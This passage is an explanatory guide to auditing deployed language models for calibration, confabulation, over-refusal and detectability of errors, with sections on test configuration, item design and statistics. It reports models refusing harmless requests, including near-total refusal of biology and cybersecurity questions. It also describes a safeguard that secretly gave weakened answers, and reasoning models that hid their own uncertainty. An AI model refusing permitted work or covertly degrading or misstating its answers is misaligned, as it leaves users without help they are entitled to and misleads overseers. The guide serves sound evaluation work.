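# Auditing the reliability of deployed language models: calibration, confabulation, over-refusal and detectability of errors

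## What a reliability audit asks that a capability test does not

A reliability audit of a language model is a structured test of whether people can trust the model's answers, refusals and expressions of confidence. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to text, using patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. A model is deployed once people outside the development team use it for their own purposes, for example through a chatbot on an airline's website, a research tool for lawyers or the software on a phone.

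Those people seldom use the model alone. The company that offers the service adds standing instructions, tools such as web search, filters that stop some requests, and sometimes a fallback model that takes over when the main one declines. All of this together is the deployed configuration, and an audit has to cover the whole of it because the parts can fail in combination. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and no component seems to have failed by itself. Some real failures have been simpler. Air Canada's chatbot gave out inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently the work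 of an AI system.

### What a score leaves out

A capability benchmark measures the percentage of a fixed set of problems that a model answers correctly, judged against an answer key. These scores have risen quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models gained 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions meant to be hard for AI. The leading models' scores have also become so close that cost and reliability may now matter more in choosing between them.

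A capability test measures how often a model is right. Someone about to act on a single answer needs to know other things, such as whether the model would show any doubt if that answer were wrong. An accuracy score can also hide complete failures. *Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation of twelve models as tools for medical assessment, ran each model three times. Most were highly accurate whenever they finished the task, but several that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another. A tester who saw only the good run would have ranked them among the best.

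An audit therefore covers four questions. The most mathematical is about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its correctness. If a chatbot tells a traveller that it is 80% sure of each of 100 train times, and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated. If only 55 are right, it is overconfident, and the traveller will miss trains whose times they would have checked if the chatbot had reported lower confidence.

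An audit also measures how often the model confabulates, or presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. For example, someone asks for a history of a local canal, and the model supplies the title, author and publisher of a book that does not exist. Most sources call this hallucination. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a narrower use of "confabulation" in the literature, for arbitrary errors that tend to change when the question is repeated. That use excludes a common misconception that the model repeats every time. The broad sense suits an audit better, because a consistent error misleads readers at least as much as a random one.

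Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which the model declines a harmless request. For example, a parent who wants to store incompatible cleaning products apart asks which ones are dangerous to mix, and the model refuses to answer.

Finally, detectability is how well a user or developer can tell a wrong answer from a right one without already knowing the truth. Anyone can check the total on a short shopping bill by adding it up again, but a reader can't tell from the text alone that a treaty date is wrong when it appears in the same fluent prose as a right one.

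### Two ways of not answering

A model can also abstain, declining to answer because it does not know or because the question has no answer. This is often the best thing it can do. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The owner has not mentioned the dog's weight, so a reliable model asks for it or explains that it is missing. *AbstentionBench* counts a bare "I don't know", a caveat, a request for clarification and a partial answer as abstention, and it includes questions that rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training.

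Refusal on policy grounds has a different cause. The developer has decided that the model should not help with certain requests, for example because they are dangerous or infringe copyright, so the model declines even when it could answer. A model that will not discuss veterinary drugs at all and a model that needs the dog's weight first both leave the owner without a dose, and a careless grader would grade them the same. But fixing the over-cautious model requires a change of policy or training, whereas the other can answer once the owner provides the weight.

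### Two models with the same score

Suppose a payroll clerk asks two models the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B answers 70, getting 60 right and 10 wrong, and says it does not know the answers to the other 30. A capability benchmark gives both models 60%.

The clerk cannot tell the wrong answers from the right ones and acts on every answer the model gives. Model A therefore leads to 40 mistakes, while model B leads to 10 mistakes and 30 lookups. If a lookup takes five minutes and fixing a mistake takes an hour, the clerk spends 40 hours with A and 12.5 hours with B. Model B would take more time only if a lookup took longer than fixing a mistake, as it might for someone solving a crossword.

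Some real models are equally accurate but give wrong answers at different rates. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the reference descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, and nearly all of the difference arose because Llama abstained more. Larger models show the same pattern. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 factual questions to 36 models and told them to answer only when confident. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Of the questions they did not get right, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly and GPT-5 81%, or about 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions asked.

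Declining to answer also makes a model less useful, and on *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a benchmark that counts only right answers encourages models to guess, because it gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

### From HELM to the present models

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios and reported calibration beside accuracy, along with five other measures such as robustness and toxicity. Not every measure suited every scenario, so it covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations. Higher accuracy went with worse calibration on HellaSwag, where the model picks the sensible continuation of a passage, but with better calibration on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. An auditor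 therefore cannot infer one from the other and has to measure both.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, examined what happens as developers make models bigger and train them to follow instructions. It tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science problems and practical text editing. It used 15 natural phrasings for each task and classified every response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Bigger and more instructable models gave more correct answers. But the instruction-trained models also gave many more incorrect answers than the raw models, because they avoided fewer questions. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Models that did were not much more likely to do so when the questions were harder. A model might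 get 50-digit additions right and then fail at "Add 3913 and 92", so a user could not find a range of easy questions on which errors were improbable.

The same team asked people to judge the models' outputs, and they often accepted wrong answers as correct. Errors were rare enough and checkers good enough to create a safe zone only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify. Most participants were not experts, so specialists checking work in their own field might do better.

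In this study, "avoidance" includes abstentions, policy refusals and output that nobody could read as an answer. Much of what the raw early models produced was of this last kind, so their avoidance was often not a sign of self-knowledge. Much of the avoidance that disappeared as models improved was visible failure, and its loss made errors harder to detect more than it made models less modest.

Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or that reason at length before answering, which is how most leading models now work. In a follow-up document, they collected dozens of examples of the same faults in newer systems, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, but offered these as anecdotes. *AbstentionBench* provides firmer evidence. Across 20 datasets, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) rightly abstained about as often as one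 with 8 billion. Extra training in reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, based on two reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts. Some of those models expressed uncertainty in their working and then gave a definite answer anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models similarly carried an internal indication that a problem had no solution but failed to express it.

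Other kinds of tuning can also make models less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to respond more warmly raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average.

The newest models confabulate much less, though the improvement is uneven. When *AA-Omniscience* appeared in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net score, right minus wrong per 100 questions, was 4.8. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, or about two-thirds of the questions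 it didn't get right. The pattern Zhou and colleagues found is still present in some leading models but not in others, so it results from developers' choices rather than from scale itself.

The kind of question matters too. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes an experiment with 350 short questions. Models tended to abstain when asked about invented entities and did worst on real but obscure ones.

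Over-refusal does not always fall when hallucination does. Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more harmless requests in cyber-related coding tests. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, but *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the outside tester Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both reports can be true because they cover different subjects, so a biologist could learn little from Anthropic's figure about how often Fable 5 would refuse their questions.

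Recent evidence is thinnest on detectability. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models graduate economics problems with and without a misleading detail. The detail cut the share of written reasoning that matched the reference solution from 58% to 46%, but the explanations stayed just as coherent. This result doesn't measure whether readers notice the errors, though a reader would probably miss errors of this kind. For agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found only marginal improvement over time on many of its reliability measures.

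### Who audits, and with what access

How much an auditor can learn depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, as any customer does. With white-box access, they can examine the model's internals and how the developer trained it. Grey-box access falls between the two and includes some documents or logs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches these levels to five kinds of auditor.

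| Auditor | Usual access | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own teams | White-box | Examine training data and processes; run internal safety tests |
| Trusted third parties | Grey-box | Review documents and test protocols; test under controlled access |
| Regulators and government agencies | Grey-box or white-box | Check compliance with legal requirements; review documentation or logs |
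| Outside researchers and civil society | Black-box | Probe the deployed system through its inputs and outputs |
| Users | Black-box | Report failures that they meet in everyday use |

The developer has the most information about a model and the most to gain from a good result. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's own testing put the hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra at 4.2%, down from 12.2%. The gain may well be real, but in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford complained that the model's technical documentation does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

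Independent testers depend on the access developers give them. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, evaluated Claude Fable 5 before its launch, but no outsider could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the assessor may publish. Academics have the most freedom with models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download, such as the LLaMA and BLOOM models that Zhou and colleagues studied.

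Black-box access is enough for much of a reliability audit. An outsider can ask a model how sure it is, count its confabulations and refusals, and show its answers to readers to see whether they notice errors. It is harder to establish from outside exactly what produced those answers. If the same question gets a different reply from one day to the next, the cause may be chance, a new system prompt or a different model.

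## Deciding exactly which version of the system to test

Before writing any questions, an auditor has to choose one deployed configuration to test, which mostly means deciding whose experience the audit should describe. The model's name isn't specific enough, because "Claude Fable 5" refers to a set of trained weights, and customers use those weights with settings, instructions and safeguards that can change from day to day. In June 2026, one testing company published two scores, almost 38 points apart, for Claude Fable 5 on the same science questions, and neither was a mistake.

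### What changes the result

Developers save many versions of a model during training, and one public name can cover more than one of them. OpenAI noted in a footnote to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the version of its older GPT-5.6 Sol used in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the one in the API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model).

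Most leading models can also spend more or less time reasoning before they answer. Fortune reported that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then looked into reverting the change. It said the higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers cannot buy.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, can hide or repair a fault. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and the related model Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the two models, reports that changes to the system prompt of the claude.ai chat service largely fixed the problem. A developer who calls the model through the API with a different prompt does not get those changes.

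Results also depend on the model's tools and on the harness, the program that connects the model to them. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. OpenAI explained that its own harness changes two settings to better match real use. Search can also affect refusals. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that its safety filters check everything the model reads, including search results, files and memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. An audit with search switched off could miss refusals triggered by search results.

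Developers often test models without the filters. OpenAI ran the main safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without system-level safeguards, to check that the model behaves well by itself. This is reasonable for a developer, but the results cannot show how often the complete product refuses a harmless request.

### Claude Fable 5: the model or the product

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, have the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, adds classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the development of advanced AI, and for attempts to copy the model. At launch, Anthropic said the new safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

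In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and the app notified the user. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback.

Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes several behaviors that could spoil a careless audit. The API returns a refusal as a successful response with a refusal code, often with no text. A test script that checks only for error messages will record a blank answer, which the grader will probably mark wrong. A classifier can also interrupt an answer partway through. If the text is arriving as the model writes it, the fallback model continues from the partial answer, so two models write one reply; otherwise the fallback model starts over. After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so an auditor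 testing Fable 5 should put each question in a new conversation.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside evaluators handled the refusals. Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers, which were given on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and Fable 5 came first. Vals AI published one set of scores that included fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, also gave a separate score for the tasks Fable 5 completed without help. The table adds Vals AI's later results for Fable 5.1, from its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

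| Test | Fallback answers included | Refusals or fallbacks count as failures | Only tasks the model handled alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% | Not given |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science), Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% | At least 89% (calculated) |
| Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 | 22.0% | Not given | 22.8% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 42% (calculated) |

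The overall Vals Index hardly moved, while the GPQA Diamond ranking fell from second to 94th. An average over many subjects can hide the fact that a product is nearly useless in one of them.

The two GPQA scores together also limit how many questions Fable 5 could have answered wrongly. They differ by 37.6 points because Fable 5 refused that share of the questions and Opus 4.8 then got them right. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.4% of the questions itself. It got 55.56% of the whole set right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 89%, and it gave wrong answers to at most 6.8% of the set. Most of the questions it didn't get right were refusals, which someone who saw only the 55.56% score could mistake for wrong answers.

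On SRE Bench, fallback models assisted with 195 of 262 tasks. The percentages correspond to 60 successes in total, 28 of them without assistance. Fable 5.1 therefore succeeded on 42% of the tasks it handled alone (28 of 67). This is the highest of the three figures but the least useful for comparison, because the classifiers determined which 67 tasks it handled alone, and those may have been easier than the rest. A fair comparison would test other models on the same 67 tasks.

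Even careful reports can omit details needed to check their results. Agents' Last Exam reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and that the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. Combining that with the 22.8% pass rate on the other 65% would give 21.0% overall, a point below the published figure. The evaluators may have counted refused and diverted tasks differently, but readers would need the task counts to check.

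The right version to test depends on who uses the system. The first column applies to a person in Anthropic's app with automatic switching on, because they receive the fallback answers. The second column applies to a company that uses the API with no fallback. Nobody gets the third column's results across a whole set of questions, but they help a developer work out whether a bad result comes from the model or the filter. The most useful report gives the score for the chosen configuration, the share of questions that fell back, and separate results for each model that answered.

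Both approaches assume that the auditor can see when a safeguard has acted. For the first two days after launch, this was not always true. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, on the blog thezvi, reproduces the original wording, which lists methods including altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. While the safeguard was hidden, an outside auditor could have recorded every reply in full and still attributed the poor ones to the model's lack of ability. After strong criticism, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback.

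Contract terms can also rule out testing a configuration. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for Fable 5, so the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

### GPT-6 Astra: a rate that changed twice

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that the model's reported rate on OpenAI's internal hallucination test had changed twice by the following evening.

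| Copy of the launch post | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because these settings are still changing.

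That is plausible, but both models' rates fell in the same revision, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and later returned to exactly their old values. This looks more like a switch between two versions of the test or its grading than random variation, though OpenAI has not published enough detail to confirm it. Astra hallucinates about a third as often as its predecessor according to the first pair of figures, and about a fifth as often according to the second.

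Reuel and Hardy, the Stanford researchers, pointed out that OpenAI had not even given the number of test items. With that number, a reader could work out how much of the change chance might explain. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent items, an approximate 95% range is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the test had 200 items, a measured rate of 4.2% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 7.0%, and a result of 2% on another 200 items would be unsurprising. With 5,000 items in each test, the interval would be about 3.6% to 4.8%, and sampling chance alone would be very unlikely to explain a drop to 2%.

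The 4.2% rate is also hard to apply to a product. OpenAI stated that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", which presumably means the best result at any level of reasoning. The best accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate might come from different levels, in which case no single setting would give a customer both. OpenAI also ran the tests in its research environment or through the API, and it warned that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because of its system prompt and tools. An auditor of ChatGPT should treat 4.2% as a rough guide and measure the rate again in the product, at the effort level its users have.

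### The same model from different hosts

Many companies sell access to models they did not develop. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so each host decides how to run it. A host may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, cut off long inputs, format conversations differently or add filters. Any of these choices can change the model's answers without changing its name.

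Closed models can also vary between hosts. Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier for Fable 5 on its own services on August 6, 2026, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry to follow. In the meantime, the same biology question could get an answer from Fable 5 on one service and a refusal on another. According to Anthropic's guide to fallbacks, those three hosts also lack the built-in fallback option, so developers there have to code the retry themselves.

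An auditor can compare two hosts by sending both the same questions and counting the answers whose grades differ. Suppose that, of 200 questions, 20 are answered correctly only on host A and 5 only on host B. If the hosts were equivalent, each kind of difference would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, would occur only about 4 times in 1,000, so the auditor could reasonably conclude that the hosts differ. For an open model, it is best to compare each host with a copy that the auditor runs using the published weights at full precision, because two hosts might have altered the model in the same way.

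### Changes over time under one name

The history of Fable 5 shows how quickly an audit can go out of date. The dates and details come from Anthropic's help page, system card and two announcements, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What changed in Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch, with most biology and chemistry requests going to Opus 4.8 |
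| June 11 | A visible fallback replaces the hidden safeguard on AI development |
| July 1 | Return after a suspension under US export controls, with a new classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often |
| August 6 | A new classifier cuts biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests; the biology fallback is now Opus 5 |

Suppose an auditor sent 100 school biology questions to Fable 5 in June, and 40 fell back to Opus 4.8. If the 85% reduction applied evenly, only 6 would fall back after August 6, so the audit's refusal figure would be badly out of date. Its other figures would be out of date too, because Fable 5 would now write 34 of the answers that had come from Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 would write the other 6. The new answers could contain different errors and express different levels of confidence.

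Customers may be using different configurations on the same day. Axios reported in September 2026, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, that some users could see about 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity requests. App users can also turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation.

Anthropic announced these changes, so auditors at least know when they happened. To catch unannounced ones, an auditor can keep a fixed, private set of questions, run it every week or month, and compare results between dates using the same method as for two hosts. A difference shows that something in the system has changed, though usually not what.

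Sometimes a model's score changes because of the testing, even though the model is the same. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the model's June score on the Vals Index as 75.15%, but the top of the page now shows 66.54%. The model's score on LegalBench, a legal reasoning test, is still 88.56%, so Vals AI has probably changed the contents of the index. On September 22, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on a health test because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It also cautions that scores for older models in the same document may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

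### The record to keep and when to test again

Another person can repeat an audit only if the auditor has recorded the whole configuration. The examples below are for an imaginary homework service that uses Fable 5 through the API.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Users and channel | Pupils aged 16 to 18, through the homework service's website |
| Host and dates | Anthropic's API, October 12 to 14, 2026 |
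| Model | The exact identifier requested, and the model that produced each answer |
| Settings | High reasoning effort; temperature (randomness) 1; the limit on answer length |
| Instructions | The complete system prompt, with its version number |
| Tools | Web search on; memory off; the version of the connecting software |
| Filters and fallback | Fallback to Opus 5; classifier version unknown |
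| Questions and grading | Version of the item set, 600 items, three runs each; the grader and its instructions |
| Raw results | Every response in full, with the time, the refusal category and each model attempted |

Outsiders can rarely learn the version of a classifier, so an auditor can enter "unknown" along with the date, which lets someone match the results to a later announcement. When testing through Anthropic's API, the auditor should save the list of attempts as well as the final reply, because a request that goes straight to the fallback model has no fallback marker in its text. An auditor who corrects a published figure should keep the old figure visible beside the new one and explain the change. Chen asked AI companies for something similar after the Astra launch.

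A new model version, or a new default level of reasoning, calls for a full audit. So does a move to another host, unless a comparison on the same questions shows no meaningful difference. Smaller changes may need only part of the work:

- If the developer changes a filter or fallback model, repeat the refusal tests in the affected subjects, then all the other measures on questions that a different model now answers.
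- If the service changes its system prompt or tools, repeat a sample from every measure, and the full audit if the sample shows a difference.
- If the auditor changes the questions or the grader, regrade or rerun the old system as well, since the two sets of scores are otherwise not comparable.
- If the regular check finds a difference that no announcement explains, repeat it the next day to rule out a temporary fault, and run the full audit if the difference remains.

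## Choosing the questions and grading the answers

The record for the imaginary homework service lists 600 items. If all of them were school questions with known answers, the audit could measure accuracy, but it would find few needless refusals and show little about what the model does when it doesn't know something. An auditor therefore includes several groups of items, because each fault appears mainly with certain kinds of questions.

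### Six groups of items

The examples here suit the homework service's pupils.

| Group | Example | What the responses reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | Why does ice float on water? | Accuracy, the match between confidence and accuracy, and needless abstention |
| Questions beyond the system's knowledge | What did our headteacher say in assembly on Monday? | Whether the model abstains or invents an answer |
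| False-premise questions, with answerable controls | Why did Marie Curie turn down her second Nobel Prize? Control: Why did she receive it? | Whether the model corrects the error, and whether it also objects to sound questions |
| Ordinary harmless tasks | Shorten this paragraph about rivers. | Refusals and faults in everyday use |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | How did plague spread so quickly in 1348? | Over-refusal |
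| Truly harmful requests | How can I poison a classmate? | Whether the model still refuses when it should |

The controls prevent a model from scoring well by treating every question the same way. A model that objected to every question would get full marks on the false-premise questions, so each one needs a matching question with a sound premise. If a model corrects 45 of 50 false premises but also objects to 20 of the 50 matching questions, its objections are a poor guide to which questions are faulty. A model that never refused anything would have an over-refusal rate of zero, and its failure would show up only on requests that are actually harmful.

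The questions that lie beyond a system's knowledge depend on its configuration. A model with no tools can't answer a question about last week's election, but one with web search can easily. The questions chosen for this group should also cover both invented people and places and real but obscure ones, because models handle the two differently.

Before any testing, at least two people who know the service's rules should decide whether each sensitive request is harmless. The auditor should drop any request they can't agree on. Otherwise the over-refusal rate will partly measure disagreement about policy.

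### Benchmarks, experts and usage logs

Public benchmarks cost little to use, and an auditor can compare the results with published ones. If the auditor's score differs greatly from the developer's, the host or the test script may be faulty. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to read the items themselves and to watch for benchmarks so easy that they no longer separate the best models. It deals mainly with capability tests, but this advice applies equally to an audit.

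Experts can write unpublished questions about the service's own subject. A chemistry teacher, for example, knows which misconceptions pupils bring to class and can turn them into believable false premises. Experts are less good at predicting which questions will be hard for a model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, analysed 22 leading models and found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned to GPQA Diamond items and how hard those items were for the models. A short trial run is a better way to estimate difficulty.

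Usage logs contain the questions people ask, including misspelled and half-finished ones. They have no answer key, and the auditor has to remove personal information from them. The product's past behavior also affects which questions appear. If the homework service has blocked biology questions all term, pupils may have stopped asking them, leaving too few in recent logs. The auditor could draw the ordinary tasks and most of the answerable questions from logs, ask experts to write the false-premise and sensitive items, and add a small public benchmark for comparison.

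### Contamination and freezing

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 public questions and can answer 60% of the rest. It will score 72%, although its accuracy on new questions is 60%. Contamination can also make the model look better calibrated, because it will be confident and right on the memorised items.

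A model with web search can also find published answers during the test. NAAIMES suggests switching off internet access where the test doesn't need it. But if users have search, switching it off means testing a different configuration from the one deployed, so private questions are a better remedy. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a testing programme NIST has begun, in which the data is sealed off from developers.

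Auditors risk leaking private questions each time they send them to another company's model, so they should check how long the host keeps prompts and hold some questions in reserve. Writing new questions to the same pattern as the public ones can also help detect contamination. If accuracy falls from 85% on the public questions to 70% on the new ones, either the model had seen the public questions or the new ones are harder. Auditors can help settle which by testing a model trained before the public questions appeared, because it should do equally well on both sets if they are equally hard.

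Before the main run, the auditor freezes the items, the answer key, the grading instructions and the rules for excluding faulty items. An auditor who can still change these after seeing the results may unintentionally remove items because their results were unwelcome. If an item's answer key later turns out to be wrong, the auditor should remove the item for every system and report the results with and without it.

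Testers need a separate set of items for trial runs. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests 70–80% of items for tuning prompts and settings and 20–30% for the final result, though it notes that the number of items matters more than the percentage. That split suits someone searching for a model's best performance. An auditor has already fixed the prompt and settings and needs to tune only the grading, so a few dozen separate items may be enough.

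### How many items

The number of items depends on how precise the answer has to be. Rearranging the formula for a 95% range in the previous section gives

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²,

where *p* is the expected rate and *E* is the acceptable margin of error. The formula gives its largest answer when *p* is 50%, so an auditor with no idea of the rate can safely use that value. For a margin of 5 percentage points, it gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 384 items. The margin is smaller for less common events: 384 items fix a true rate of 10% to within about 3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

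These numbers apply to each group separately. If the auditor splits the homework service's 600 items evenly among the six groups, each group gets 100, and a 10% rate has a margin of nearly 6 points. The auditor may prefer to put 300 items in the group that matters most and fewer in the others.

The usual formula for confidence intervals is unreliable for small samples and rare failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. With 1 failure in 50, the formula gives a range from −1.9% to 5.9%, but a failure rate can't be negative. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, gives about 0.4% to 10.5%.

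When an auditor sees no failures, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the system has been proved perfect. A better method is to find the true failure rate that would produce no failures only 5% of the time. For 300 trials, solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 1%. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 trials therefore cannot rule out a true rate of about 1%, or 100 failures in every 10,000 uses. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same rate.

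All of these ranges treat the items as a random sample from a larger population of questions. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones, and two models can differ clearly on the first without differing clearly on the second. Pupils will ask new questions, so the homework service needs to estimate accuracy on the wider population. It also has to account for how often pupils ask each type of question. If the model fails on 20% of false-premise questions, and such questions make up 3% of what pupils ask, these failures occur in 0.6% of all uses.

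### Repeated runs and rewordings

A model can give different answers to the same question, so the homework audit runs each item three times. This produces 1,800 answers from 600 questions, but they are usually worth less than answers to 1,800 different questions. The margin for an average over *n* questions, each asked *k* times, is

1.96 × √((*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*),

where *B* is the variance between questions and *W* is the variance between answers to the same question. Extra runs reduce only the second part.

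Suppose a model answers 200 questions three times each and fails 10% of the time overall. If it always fails on the same 20 questions, the extra runs add no information, and the margin of error is 4.2 percentage points. If every question instead has a 10% chance of failure on each run, the margin falls to 2.4 points. An auditor who treats the 600 answers as independent will report 2.4 points in both cases. These margins are calculated from standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that recent work found the standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40–60% too small.

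The same paper recommends resampling whole questions. A computer draws 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and keeps every answer to each question it draws. It calculates the failure rate and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of those rates.

Repeating a prompt is most useful for finding intermittent failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 5% of the time, three runs have only a 14% chance of catching it, and the auditor needs 59 runs for a 95% chance. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested about 90 safety prompts, first with three runs each at the least random setting and then with many more runs at several settings. Models that looked similar in the short test could have quite different failure rates in the long one. Broadwater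 cautions that repeated answers from a live service may not be fully independent, because they can share a temporary fault. Spreading the runs over several days reduces this problem.

Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on the phrasing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under an equivalent wording from errors that recur under every wording. It calls the recurring errors "confabulation", which is almost the opposite of the narrow sense described earlier, so readers should check the definition before comparing rates from different papers. Calculations of the confidence interval should group rewordings of the same question, just as they group repeated runs.

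### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same questions, the auditor should compare them question by question. Suppose that, on 200 questions, both models are right on 150, both are wrong on 22, only model A is right on 20, and only model B is right on 8. Model A's accuracy is 85% and model B's is 79%. If the auditor treats these as unrelated scores, the difference is 6 percentage points with a margin of error of 7.5, so the models might be equally good.

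But the 172 questions on which they agree tell the auditor nothing about which is better. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of questions that only one model got right, the margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

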